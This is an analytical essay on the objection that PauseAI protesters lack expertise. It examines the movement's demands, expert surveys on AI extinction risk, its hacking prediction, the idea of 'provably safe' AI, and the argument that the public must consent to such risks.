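# Do AI protesters lack expertise? PauseAI's reply that the public must consent

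## The protests of 2023 and the objection that the protesters are not experts

PauseAI is a protest movement that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until developers can build them safely and democratic institutions can control them. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold to found it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Its main concern is extinction risk, the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Some of its protesters are students, teachers and freelance writers, and the expertise objection holds that such people lack the technical knowledge or standing to demand a halt. PauseAI answers partly by pointing to experts who share its fear, and partly with the consent reply, which holds that people exposed to a risk of extinction have a right to a say in whether anyone takes it,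 whatever their technical knowledge.

### Five people in Brussels, seven in London

The early protests were tiny. Politico counted five protesters when PauseAI, then a new group, gathered outside Microsoft's Innovation Center in Brussels on 23 May 2023. The group chose Microsoft because the company had put $13 billion into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. PauseAI (2023) wanted governments, especially the EU, to hold a summit on the dangers of AI and to pause development until they were ready for it. In its press release, the group cited a finding that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of superhuman AI ending humanity, and asked whether readers would board an aeroplane with the same odds of crashing. One protester carried a placard calling a 10 percent risk of extinction unacceptable.

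Meindertsma remembered seven protesters when he described the protest a year later to the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024). He also remembered that Politico's headline had called them a "rag-tag group", which he thought was fair. He said they were not professional protesters, only people scared by the technology.

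Whether the Brussels protest was the first depends on what counts as a protest. PauseAI calls it the movement's first public action, but a list of past protests on one version of its website includes earlier ones at Google DeepMind's London office from 19 May and at OpenAI's San Francisco office on 20 May. Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, in the Islington Tribune, dates the protests from a "two-man demo" in King's Cross, where DeepMind has its office.

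Khatsenkova (2023) reported in the Euronews article *Could AI lead us to extinction?* that the group had nearly 300 members by mid-June, far more than had been visible at its protests. In London that summer, WIRED met seven young men, among them a politics student and an employee of an AI safety nonprofit. Britain had announced on 7 June that it would host a summit on AI safety, which was half of what the Brussels protesters had wanted, though nothing suggests that they caused it. For a protest outside the government's Office for AI on 29 June, PauseAI (2023) therefore pressed the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, for the other half, a national pause, before the summit if possible.

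### What the protesters want halted

The fullest statement of the demand is a proposal in which PauseAI (2024) set out an international treaty, for every UN member state to sign, and a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty would forbid the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless their developers can guarantee safety. A system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of these tests:

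- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a computer performs;
- its developers expect its capabilities to exceed those of GPT-4.

The agency would also have to approve training runs for models above a much lower size, which the proposal suggests setting at a billion parameters. That is a thousandth of the size limit for the ban, but it only requires developers to ask permission.

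The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that its target is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and that almost all existing AI would remain legal. However, developers passed the GPT-4 threshold long ago, and a ban on those terms would now stop them from training successors to models that people use every day.

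Before the halt could end, developers would have to know how to build such systems safely (PauseAI says "provably", a word that has caused it trouble). The systems would also have to come under democratic control, meaning that institutions answerable to the public would make the decisions, rather than companies alone. PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may have no solution. In that case, it writes, nobody should ever train these systems, so the pause could be permanent.

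People who protest under the PauseAI name belong to more than one organisation. Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, describes it in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* as a separate legal entity from the other PauseAIs. It registered as a nonprofit in California in January 2024. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 fundraising post for the other organisation, da Rui and Fournes also say that PauseAI US has its own leaders and approach. Some readers of that post replied that the public will never tell the two apart, and that each will get credit and blame for what the other does. They are probably right about the public, but it is still a mistake to treat a statement by one as the policy of the other.

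### Four complaints under one name

People who call the protesters amateurs may be making different complaints, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

The crudest version of the objection is that the protesters have no credentials. It is hard to find a critic who argues this outright, though some imply it with words like "rag-tag". The closest explicit statement is in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, where one reader passed on a worry from a private group chat that the people now building support for a global ban are "not highly competent political actors". The worry was that more capable operators would therefore take over any public pressure they raised. For example, AI companies might set up a sham body for self-regulation, win it a seat on the panel that licenses research, and then license only themselves. PauseAI's side called the concern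 valid and listed safeguards, including a single clear demand and a structure in which no single office controls everything. It also asked for help in hiring more competent people. But this worry is about political skill, which a doctorate in machine learning would not provide.

A more serious complaint is that the protesters cannot judge the risk, though here too critics tend to imply the point rather than argue it. When some 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a statement in 2023 ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, mocked it as tech leaders overpromising their product. If she was right, the protesters had mistaken advertising for a warning, but she was mocking the experts. In September 2026 the American conservative blog Legal Insurrection covered marches outside OpenAI and Anthropic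 in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026). The piece put the word "protests" in quotation marks and opened with scorn for the marchers' "dire warnings". The word "manufactured" suggests that the marchers picked up their fear from someone else, but it gives no reason to think the fear is mistaken, and a scientist with the same fear could be dismissed in the same way.

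Greenberg objected instead that the protesters cannot specify a workable demand. He asked Meindertsma to imagine an AI researcher or a startup founder who finds the proposal "frustratingly vague" because it would stop their work without a clear test for when it could resume. Meindertsma conceded that the proposal was "a bit vague" and that he did not know how to define the conditions for resuming. He argued that a pause is reversible and the arrival of superhuman intelligence is not, so being vague about the restart is less harmful than carrying on.

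That defence works only if the danger is real and fairly near, which the imaginary founder doubts. Still, the complaint applies to only part of the demand. PauseAI gives numbers for what would trigger the ban and lists ways to police it, from tracking chips to inspecting data centres, but it gives no test for lifting it. Amateurs are not the only people who face this complaint. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, faulted a man who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic for not saying what anyone should do about his warning.

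Specialists have drafted the kind of detail that the protesters leave out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in training, track AI chips to verify the caps, and ban research leading towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at practically everything). According to the paper, the scheme would have worked if governments had adopted it at once, but advances in AI could weaken it. PauseAI accepts this division of labour. Da Rui and Fournes write that the movement does not typically draft policy and that a crowd needs one clear demand to rally behind. With more money, however, they would hire a policy director, among other staff, to make the group's demands "rigorous".

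The last objection is the fear that amateur protest discredits the experts who share the protesters' concern. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) attributes a similar fear to the AI safety movement, which has traditionally worked through laboratories and think tanks and has held back from campaigning partly out of "concerns about being taken seriously". The article describes a habit of caution more than any one critic's argument. Violence adds to the worry. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) covered PauseAI together with Stop AI, a separate group that favours civil disobedience, when both faced questions after an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Only evidence about public opinion can settle whether protest lowers the experts' standing.

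### Who the members are

The complaint about credentials is the easiest of the four to check, at least for the leaders. Meindertsma is a database engineer who runs a software firm, Ontola. In 2024 he told Greenberg that many of the protesters were "maybe AI engineers, software engineers, people with technical backgrounds", though he gave no count. He mentioned this as a shortcoming and said the group was trying to diversify.

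Maxime Fournes, who now leads the international organisation, has the background closest to AI. He worked for about ten years in deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, with a spell in quantitative finance. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* describes him as a former machine learning engineer who joined in November 2023. Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads the German chapter, studied computer science and gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026). Holly Elmore researched evolutionary biology and then wild animal welfare before she founded PauseAI US.

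Expertise is more mixed below the leadership. The 20 or so people TIME found protesting in London in May 2024 included an Oxford undergraduate and a freelance writer. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher who writes to politicians and sometimes meets them, says he has "no technical skills". Da Rui and Fournes do not think this matters much. In their view, the specialists who brief politicians make the argument, and letters from everyone else show only that voters care.

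Some of the protesters have no technical background, but the people who run the movement do. That does not necessarily make the leaders experts in the risks they warn about.

### Who would count as an expert

A forecast of extinction from AI requires estimates of how capable future systems will become, whether their makers will be able to control them, what an uncontrolled system could do to people trying to stop it, and whether governments or companies would step in first. No single training covers all of that. In his favourite example, Meindertsma argues that AI will make it cheap to find unknown security flaws, which attackers can exploit at once but defenders need weeks to patch. As a database engineer, he can speak with some authority about patching. But getting from mass hacking to everyone's death takes further steps, about infrastructure, weapons and the aims of the system, and on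 those he is as much a layman as his listeners.

Expertise in biology is even less directly relevant. Evolutionary biologists know how selection can produce behaviour that nobody designed, but this is only an analogy, though a suggestive one, for what training does to an AI model. Schmidt grew more worried when he worked with AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, and saw up close how fast one narrow tool had improved. Even Fournes's decade in deep learning gave him experience with building existing models, and Meindertsma himself says that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before its developers train it.

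The aeroplane comparison from Brussels fails here because others can check aircraft engineers' judgement against a record of flights and crashes. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no one has a record of correctly predicting what happens after one is built.

PauseAI's FAQ describes two groups that might count as experts and casts doubt on both. AI safety researchers study the danger directly, but they may have entered the field because they already believed the danger was serious. AI researchers in general know how the systems work, but they may have chosen their careers because they expected AI to do good. Safety researchers give higher estimates of the danger on average, which could result from either bias or from a better understanding of the problem, and the surveys cannot show which.

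A test of expertise strict enough to disqualify Meindertsma would also disqualify most of the executives who assure the public that they can manage the risk, which weakens the critics' objection. PauseAI's own position is awkward too, because when Greenberg pressed Meindertsma on what would end the halt, he proposed leaving the standard to mathematicians and people with a strong background in AI safety. PauseAI's FAQ describes the second group as possibly biased.

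## How PauseAI relies on experts, and how its own technical claims have fared

PauseAI's first answer to the expertise objection is to cite experts. Its *Communication Strategy* puts "Defer to experts" at the top of its advice to members, because the danger sounds so extreme that most listeners will want to dismiss it, and a survey or a famous name is harder to dismiss than an unknown protester. PauseAI's *core messaging and talking points*, a playbook for spokespeople, calls such references "credibility anchors" and includes statements by AI companies among them.

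A PauseAI flyer lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, along with the people who wrote the standard AI textbook. It also says that experts do not fully agree, and gives Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with Bengio and Hinton, as an example of a dissenter.

Someone who reports experts accurately needs no expertise of their own, so the rule protects a maths teacher or a freelance writer from the charge of pretending to know more than they do. But it also obliges them to report experts who don't help their case, and PauseAI does not always do that. According to the playbook, surveys "consistently show" that most AI researchers expect transformative AI within a decade. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of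 AI*. The combined forecast gave machines a 10 percent chance of outdoing people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance only by 2047. "Transformative" could mean something less than that, and researchers may well expect it sooner now. Still, a spokesperson who cited the surveys for this claim would have weak evidence.

### Where the 14 percent comes from

The best-known use of the rule is the aeroplane comparison. In its FAQ, PauseAI asks readers whether they would board a test flight on a new aeroplane if its engineers thought there was a 14 percent chance of a crash. (In Brussels the figure was 10 percent.) PauseAI's *polls and surveys* attributes the 14 percent to a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that asks AI researchers about the future of their field.

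For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences in 2021. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 percent. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean answer for "extremely bad" was 14 percent, and the median was 5 percent.

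The two averages can differ this much because a few high answers pull up the mean without changing the median. Suppose ten researchers had answered 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 14, 30 and 70. The mean is 14, and the median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5. Without the person who answered 70, the mean would drop to about 8 and the median would still be 5. The real respondents were even more divided, with a quarter answering 0 and 48 percent answering 10 or more.

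The typical respondent, then, put the chance of disaster below 14 percent. The mean is still defensible, because a passenger who cannot tell which engineer is right and trusts one at random faces that risk. The comparison would work about as well with the median, since few people would board an aeroplane with a one in twenty chance of crashing.

A bigger problem is that the figure is out of date. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (15 percent) took part. The mean answer to the same question fell to 9 percent. Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The means for those questions were higher, according to an earlier version of the paper.

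| Year | What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| 2023 | AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | The same, within a hundred years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023 | The same, through failure to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

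PauseAI can therefore still quote 14 percent or more from the 2023 survey, but only for a different question, which also covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

The last row of the table is odd because people gave higher answers for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI in general. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways combined. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2022 and suggested that it was either noise or the result of people finding a more specific story more believable. The 10 percent in the Brussels press release probably came from the 2022 version of the question about losing control, which 162 people answered.

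### How far to trust the engineers

The choice of respondents can change such figures far more than the wording of the question does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a Harvard event, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent. That is about three times the researchers' figure, presumably in part because people who already worry about AI are more likely to attend.

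The same could be true of the 15 percent who answered in 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this charge in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025). The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95 percent of those who answered a question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 percent. Grace also notes that a larger 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4 percent response rate.

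That is a good reply to the charge of a skewed sample, but it does not answer Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If a question about extinction makes extinction seem more likely, it will also do so for people who have never thought about it. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which the public's estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. In the same project, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among forecasters with strong records and 3 percent among AI experts.

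Unlike aircraft engineers, AI researchers can rely only on their judgement, which was badly wrong on at least one question in their own field. In 2023 they expected it to take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, was proved with AI three years later, in November 2026.

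PauseAI's FAQ warns that people often grossly underestimate the pace of AI progress, and here it was right. But if experts can be that wrong about mathematics, their estimates of extinction risk also deserve less trust, and could be too high or too low. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She defends them mainly as proof that confident assurances of safety do not reflect what researchers believe. The surveys support that weaker conclusion, which is enough to justify taking the danger seriously.

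The comparison also leaves out what passengers would gain from the flight. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Someone who turns down a test flight loses little, whereas a permanent halt could deprive people of medicines and wealth. A 5 percent chance of everyone's death may still be far too high, but that is a judgement about values, which engineers are no better placed to make than passengers.

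### When the experts disagree

Individual experts disagree even more than the averages suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99 percent, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent, with no date attached, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there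 is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures rest on different conditions and time spans, so it makes no sense to average them.

Some critics see this disagreement as a reason not to protest. One contributor to the forum discussion *what are some criticisms of pauseai* writes that AI safety has no scientific consensus like the one on climate change, so a protest modelled on the climate movement is "extremely premature". Theresa Züger, who studies AI and society in Berlin, went further in a WIRED article on PauseAI, saying she saw no evidence for the risk at all. The article, *Meet the AI protest group campaigning against human extinction* (Meaker, 2023), also gives Meindertsma's reply that disagreement among experts is a reason to stop.

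His reply is stronger than it may sound. If half the engineers call an aeroplane safe and the other half expect a crash, a passenger who can't tell which half is right should stay on the ground. But almost every new technology has alarmed some experts, so the argument holds only when the worried experts have serious reasons. The 2023 survey offers some evidence that they do. Researchers read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, that a highly capable system will do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Of those researchers, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

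In the same survey, however, Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 percent of those who answered said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". That comes close to a majority of the experts PauseAI defers to endorsing the expertise objection. They may have had wilder fears in mind than extinction, since they gave extinction a serious probability themselves. The experts may also have gaps in their own knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts know machine learning very well but have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

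Experts who fear the risk don't necessarily support a pause. Meaker reported in 2023 that Hinton, whose warnings helped make the subject respectable, opposed one. He has since moved much closer to the protesters. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In July 2026 an article excerpted on Slashdot described activists who still rely on his estimate of the danger, which is at least 10 percent.

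Researchers as a group may have moved in the same direction. When Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39 percent chose a faster pace and 35 percent a slower one, including only 5 percent who chose "much slower". PauseAI was citing these researchers' fears to support a policy that few of them wanted. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks, and a researcher who wants to slow down does not necessarily want PauseAI's halt. Even so, deferring to experts helps PauseAI's case more now than it did when the movement began.

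### The hacking prediction

PauseAI also makes technical claims, and one of them is old enough to check. In the WIRED article, Meindertsma feared that AI-assisted hacking could cause society to collapse. Clark Barrett, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought it implausible that AI would build cyber weapons.

In a 2024 interview with Clearer Thinking, Meindertsma estimated that it cost about $100,000 to obtain a software flaw that nobody else knew of. He said AI might reduce that to cents, while repairs would still take a couple of weeks on average.

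Much of this had happened by the end of 2026. In April, Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking, and gave it first to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The aim was to give defenders the time Meindertsma thought they would lack. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but Epoch was less sure that the model was better in practice at finding them, the step Meindertsma had stressed.

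The closest match to his scenario came in October, when security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. News of the flaws got out before the emergency fixes were released. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Attackers soon broke into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of wider damage by 26 October.

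A month later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's assessment that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but of familiar kinds, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

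The capability arrived, so the database engineer was closer to the truth on that point than the Stanford professor. The collapse has not happened, and the engineer seems to have underrated the defenders, who in the PHP case found the flaws first and could restrict access to their sites while they fixed them.

One prediction proves very little, though, especially about extinction. Meindertsma did not say when the collapse would happen or what would count as one. He was also not the only person with the idea, since Grace and colleagues had included "find and patch security flaw" in their list of milestones in 2023.

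But companies have released models far beyond GPT-4, the limit in PauseAI's proposal, without a catastrophe. PauseAI did not predict one. Its FAQ says that GPT-4 was no threat to human survival and that most of the next models probably would not be either. Meindertsma told Greenberg that the next training run had a more than 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous AI, and that this was reason enough to stop. If the chance were exactly 1 percent each time, twenty runs in a row would still all be safe about 82 percent of the time, so a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against him.

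They are better evidence against the limit PauseAI chose. A treaty that had stopped training at GPT-4 would have prevented the rise in AI-aided hacking, but also everything useful that later models have done, including their part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. Its supporters would have to argue that avoiding a risk that has not materialised so far was worth losing those benefits.

### What "provably safe" would mean

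PauseAI's weakest technical claim is its condition for ending the pause, that developers should go ahead only when they can build "provably safe" AI. When Greenberg asked what the phrase meant, Meindertsma described a mathematical guarantee, available before release or even before training, that a system would not do anything very unsafe, such as escape human control or help someone make a biological or cyber weapon.

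Greenberg tested this on Meindertsma's own example. An AI that can debug code can also find security flaws, and it cannot tell whether the person asking owns the code. Greenberg asked how anyone could prove that it would only help the owner. Meindertsma called this a very good point. He said he was not convinced that anyone could build a provably safe system and did not know exactly how to define one.

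Meindertsma fell back on the claim that current systems are "provably not safe", because users had jailbroken virtually every large language model, getting it to do what its makers had tried to prevent. The logic is sound, since one counterexample refutes a guarantee, but it shows only that the makers' restrictions fail. Greenberg replied that a flashlight is not provably safe either, because someone could use it as a club. There has to be some threshold of harm, and Meindertsma did not know where to set it. He said it might be enough that a system could not escape human control, or it might need to be much safer than that.

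Both options cause trouble for him. A model could always remain under its user's control and still find thousands of unknown security flaws for that user, which is the disaster he had described a few minutes earlier. A standard strict enough to rule that out would seem to forbid any AI that is good at debugging code, including the ones that found the PHP flaws. He would leave the standard to experts, but they might never manage to write one. He had just told Greenberg that some people make strong arguments that provable safety is impossible.

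## The argument that nobody agreed to the risk

In April 2024, Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that he could understand why someone running a leading AI company might accept some danger if they expected things to go well. But he said this meant "a small group of people basically deciding the fate of all of humanity" while everyone else had no say.

That complaint is different from the claim that AI is dangerous. Someone could think the risk is worth taking and still object that nobody asked them. Meindertsma was already interested in public consent and had co-founded Argu, an online platform for involving people in political decisions. He wanted democratic societies to decide when AI development could resume, and thought they should first agree on who would own and control the resulting AI, as well as whether it was safe enough.

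### What the movement has said about consent

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US gave consent more weight than anyone else in the movement. In a May 2024 WIRED article, excerpted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, she called herself a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by their consequences, but said "the injustice that really drives me" was "the lack of consent". She was explaining why she wanted artists and writers in the movement, so she may have been thinking of their copied work as much as of extinction. A company could settle with a novelist by paying for a licence, but that would not help the people whose lives it puts at risk.

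In their mid-2026 fundraising post, PauseAI's international leaders, da Rui and Fournes, are clearly writing about catastrophe. They accuse some companies and states of keeping the race going "without the world's consent" and of gambling with everyone's lives. The charter that PauseAI (2026) drew up in March is milder, and describes the pause partly as a way to keep decisions about AI from "a handful of developers behind closed doors".

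In its formal proposal, PauseAI asks for democratic control even over AI that developers have shown to be safe, because it considers a superintelligence too powerful for one company or country. That part of the demand is about power, so it would still apply if there were no extinction risk.

Other campaigners make the same complaint. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* includes the quotation "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Sam Altman once agreed with the principle. He told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. If he were an outsider, he said, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" OpenAI never created the board, according to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical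 Race to Build Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay that quotes the interview.

None of these people was answering the expertise objection, and PauseAI's FAQ has no entry on it. PauseAI's values page advises members to respond to people who dismiss their concerns as crazy by emphasising that many members have technical backgrounds. The freelance writer at the London protest of May 2024 did not claim a right to be asked either. She pointed to Turing Award winners and the heads of AI companies, according to *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024). The full consent reply is therefore reconstructed from remarks people made for other purposes.

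### The argument in steps

Put together, the remarks suggest an argument like this:

1. Frontier AI exposes everyone to a risk of extinction.
2. Nobody may expose people to such a risk unless they agree to it.
3. The people exposed have not agreed.
4. So developers must stop until they do.

Only the claim that the risk exists requires knowledge of AI. Whether such a risk needs agreement is a moral question, and whether anyone has agreed is a political one. A maths teacher can judge both as well as an engineer can. The consent reply therefore limits the expertise objection to the first claim, but the objection still matters because the rest of the argument depends on that claim. If a critic could show that frontier AI has no chance of killing everyone, there would be no such risk for the public to consent to.

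The word "agree" is also ambiguous. If it means that every person must say yes, one refusal anywhere would stop AI for good. It could instead mean a collective decision that some people will lose, and Meindertsma's remark about democratic societies points that way. *The Right to AI* (2025) similarly draws on democratic theory, citing Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas, to argue that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people affected. Input is much less than a veto. Someone who votes against a risk and loses has had a say, but it would be odd to tell them that they consented, so "consent" is probably too strong a word for what PauseAI wants.

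### The surgeon and the patient

Patients don't need medical training to refuse a medical risk. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation will probably cure her but has a 5 percent chance of killing her. If she says no, the surgeon may think, perhaps rightly, that she is being foolish, but cannot operate. She would need medical knowledge, though, to credibly insist that the true figure is 50 percent. In much the same way, protesters can refuse a risk that experts describe without being experts themselves, though they need some expertise to correct that description.

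The comparison is flawed because the patient decides only for herself. Suppose a hundred patients must all have the operation or all go without, and sixty refuse. Either forty lose a treatment they wanted, or sixty undergo surgery against their will. A decision about AI also binds everyone, and some people would accept the risk or at least be indifferent to it. Meindertsma told Greenberg that some people, when they hear about the danger, reply that everyone would be dead and that this would be fine. He thought this was a coping mechanism. He may be right, but a movement that wants people to have a say can't ignore the answers it finds strange.

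The size of the risk matters too. There are about eight billion people, so a 10 percent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million deaths on average, and a 1 percent chance to 80 million, roughly the toll of the Second World War. It is hard to think of anyone the public would allow to take either risk without asking first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also starts from the size of the risk when it considers how governments should respond if the chance is "only" 10 percent.

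If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the case for requiring consent would be weaker. The expected toll would still be 8,000 deaths, and extinction would also prevent all future generations. But each person's chance of dying would be about what they accept on a long car journey, and nobody could measure a risk that small in a technology that does not exist yet. A rule requiring the world's permission for such a small risk would also apply to a good deal of ordinary science.

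So the moral premise needs a risk threshold, and it takes technical knowledge to tell whether AI exceeds it, which makes the expertise objection relevant again. A critic who could show that the risk is one in a million would have answered PauseAI's appeal to consent. But the typical AI researcher in the surveys put the risk at 5 percent, so the critic would have to show that this estimate is 50,000 times too high.

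### Why knowing better does not settle who decides

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund suggests a reply to the person who knows best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the jump from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In his view, nobody may rule others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. But he also thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would.

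His question is awkward for PauseAI as well. AI companies impose a risk on the public without giving it orders, but a halt is an order, and an engineer who had to stop work could fairly ask what makes the protesters boss. PauseAI's best answer is that it wants governments to give the order, and governments have a claim to authority that a protest group lacks.

Dahl's *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) discusses a case closer to AI. He argued that Americans had in effect handed the most important decisions about nuclear war to a small group of guardians who were thought to know best. The strategists knew a great deal about missiles, but their training gave them no advantage on the moral question of whether a political aim was worth risking a city. Dahl accepted that voters knew too little, and he looked for ways to inform them, including panels of citizens chosen at random.

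Other philosophers reach similar conclusions through different arguments, several of which appear in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper about whether a superintelligence could ever govern legitimately. Viehoff rejects rule by experts without doubting their expertise. Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Landemore makes the bolder claim that diverse groups deliberating together outperform individual experts. If she is right, the public would make good decisions, in addition to having the right to make them. That is plausible for deciding which risks are worth running, but less so for predicting how a machine that nobody has built will behave.

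Jason Brennan takes the other side in *Against Democracy* (2016), arguing that people have a right to competent decisions from anyone who holds political power over them. Jurors wrong a defendant if they convict him without looking at the evidence, and Brennan thinks voters often wrong their fellow citizens in the same way. He is willing to consider giving better-informed people more votes. Suppose an electorate banned frontier AI because voters confused the technology with something they had seen in a film. Engineers would lose their work, patients might lose a cure, and Brennan could say that the voters had wronged both groups.

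Brennan's argument is a real problem for anyone who thinks the public's ignorance does not matter, but it does little to support the AI companies. His standard applies to whoever decides, and nobody has shown competence at forecasting extinction. The companies also stand to make a great deal of money from one answer, and a juror with that kind of interest would be removed. Someone who accepted his argument would want the decision made by informed people with no stake in the outcome, which excludes those who run AI laboratories.

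### Whether using a chatbot counts as agreeing

ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its release, and some people take its popularity as proof that the public has already agreed. Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, rejected this in 2024. She argued that users know little about the downsides of these systems, and that many feel they would fall behind at work without them. She added that using one AI product does not mean agreeing to let anyone build a general intelligence that surpasses people.

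The point about work is the weakest of these, because it would also imply that hardly anyone agrees to use email. The distinction between using an AI product and consenting to the project of building superintelligence is enough by itself. PauseAI uses AI models to translate its website and tells members that this is fine, but nobody would take that as its permission to build superintelligence. People who have never used a chatbot would also face the same risk as people who use one every day.

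The distinction also counts against some of the companies' critics. Truthdig's essay complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. That complaint is weak for the people who signed up, but much stronger when it concerns a technology whose makers say it might kill everyone.

### Risks that people run without asking

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that every driver exposes pedestrians to a danger they never agreed to, and that most people consider this reasonable. Knowingly driving with faulty brakes, however, is reckless. If every risk required consent from everyone exposed to it, nobody could drive to work or fly over a town.

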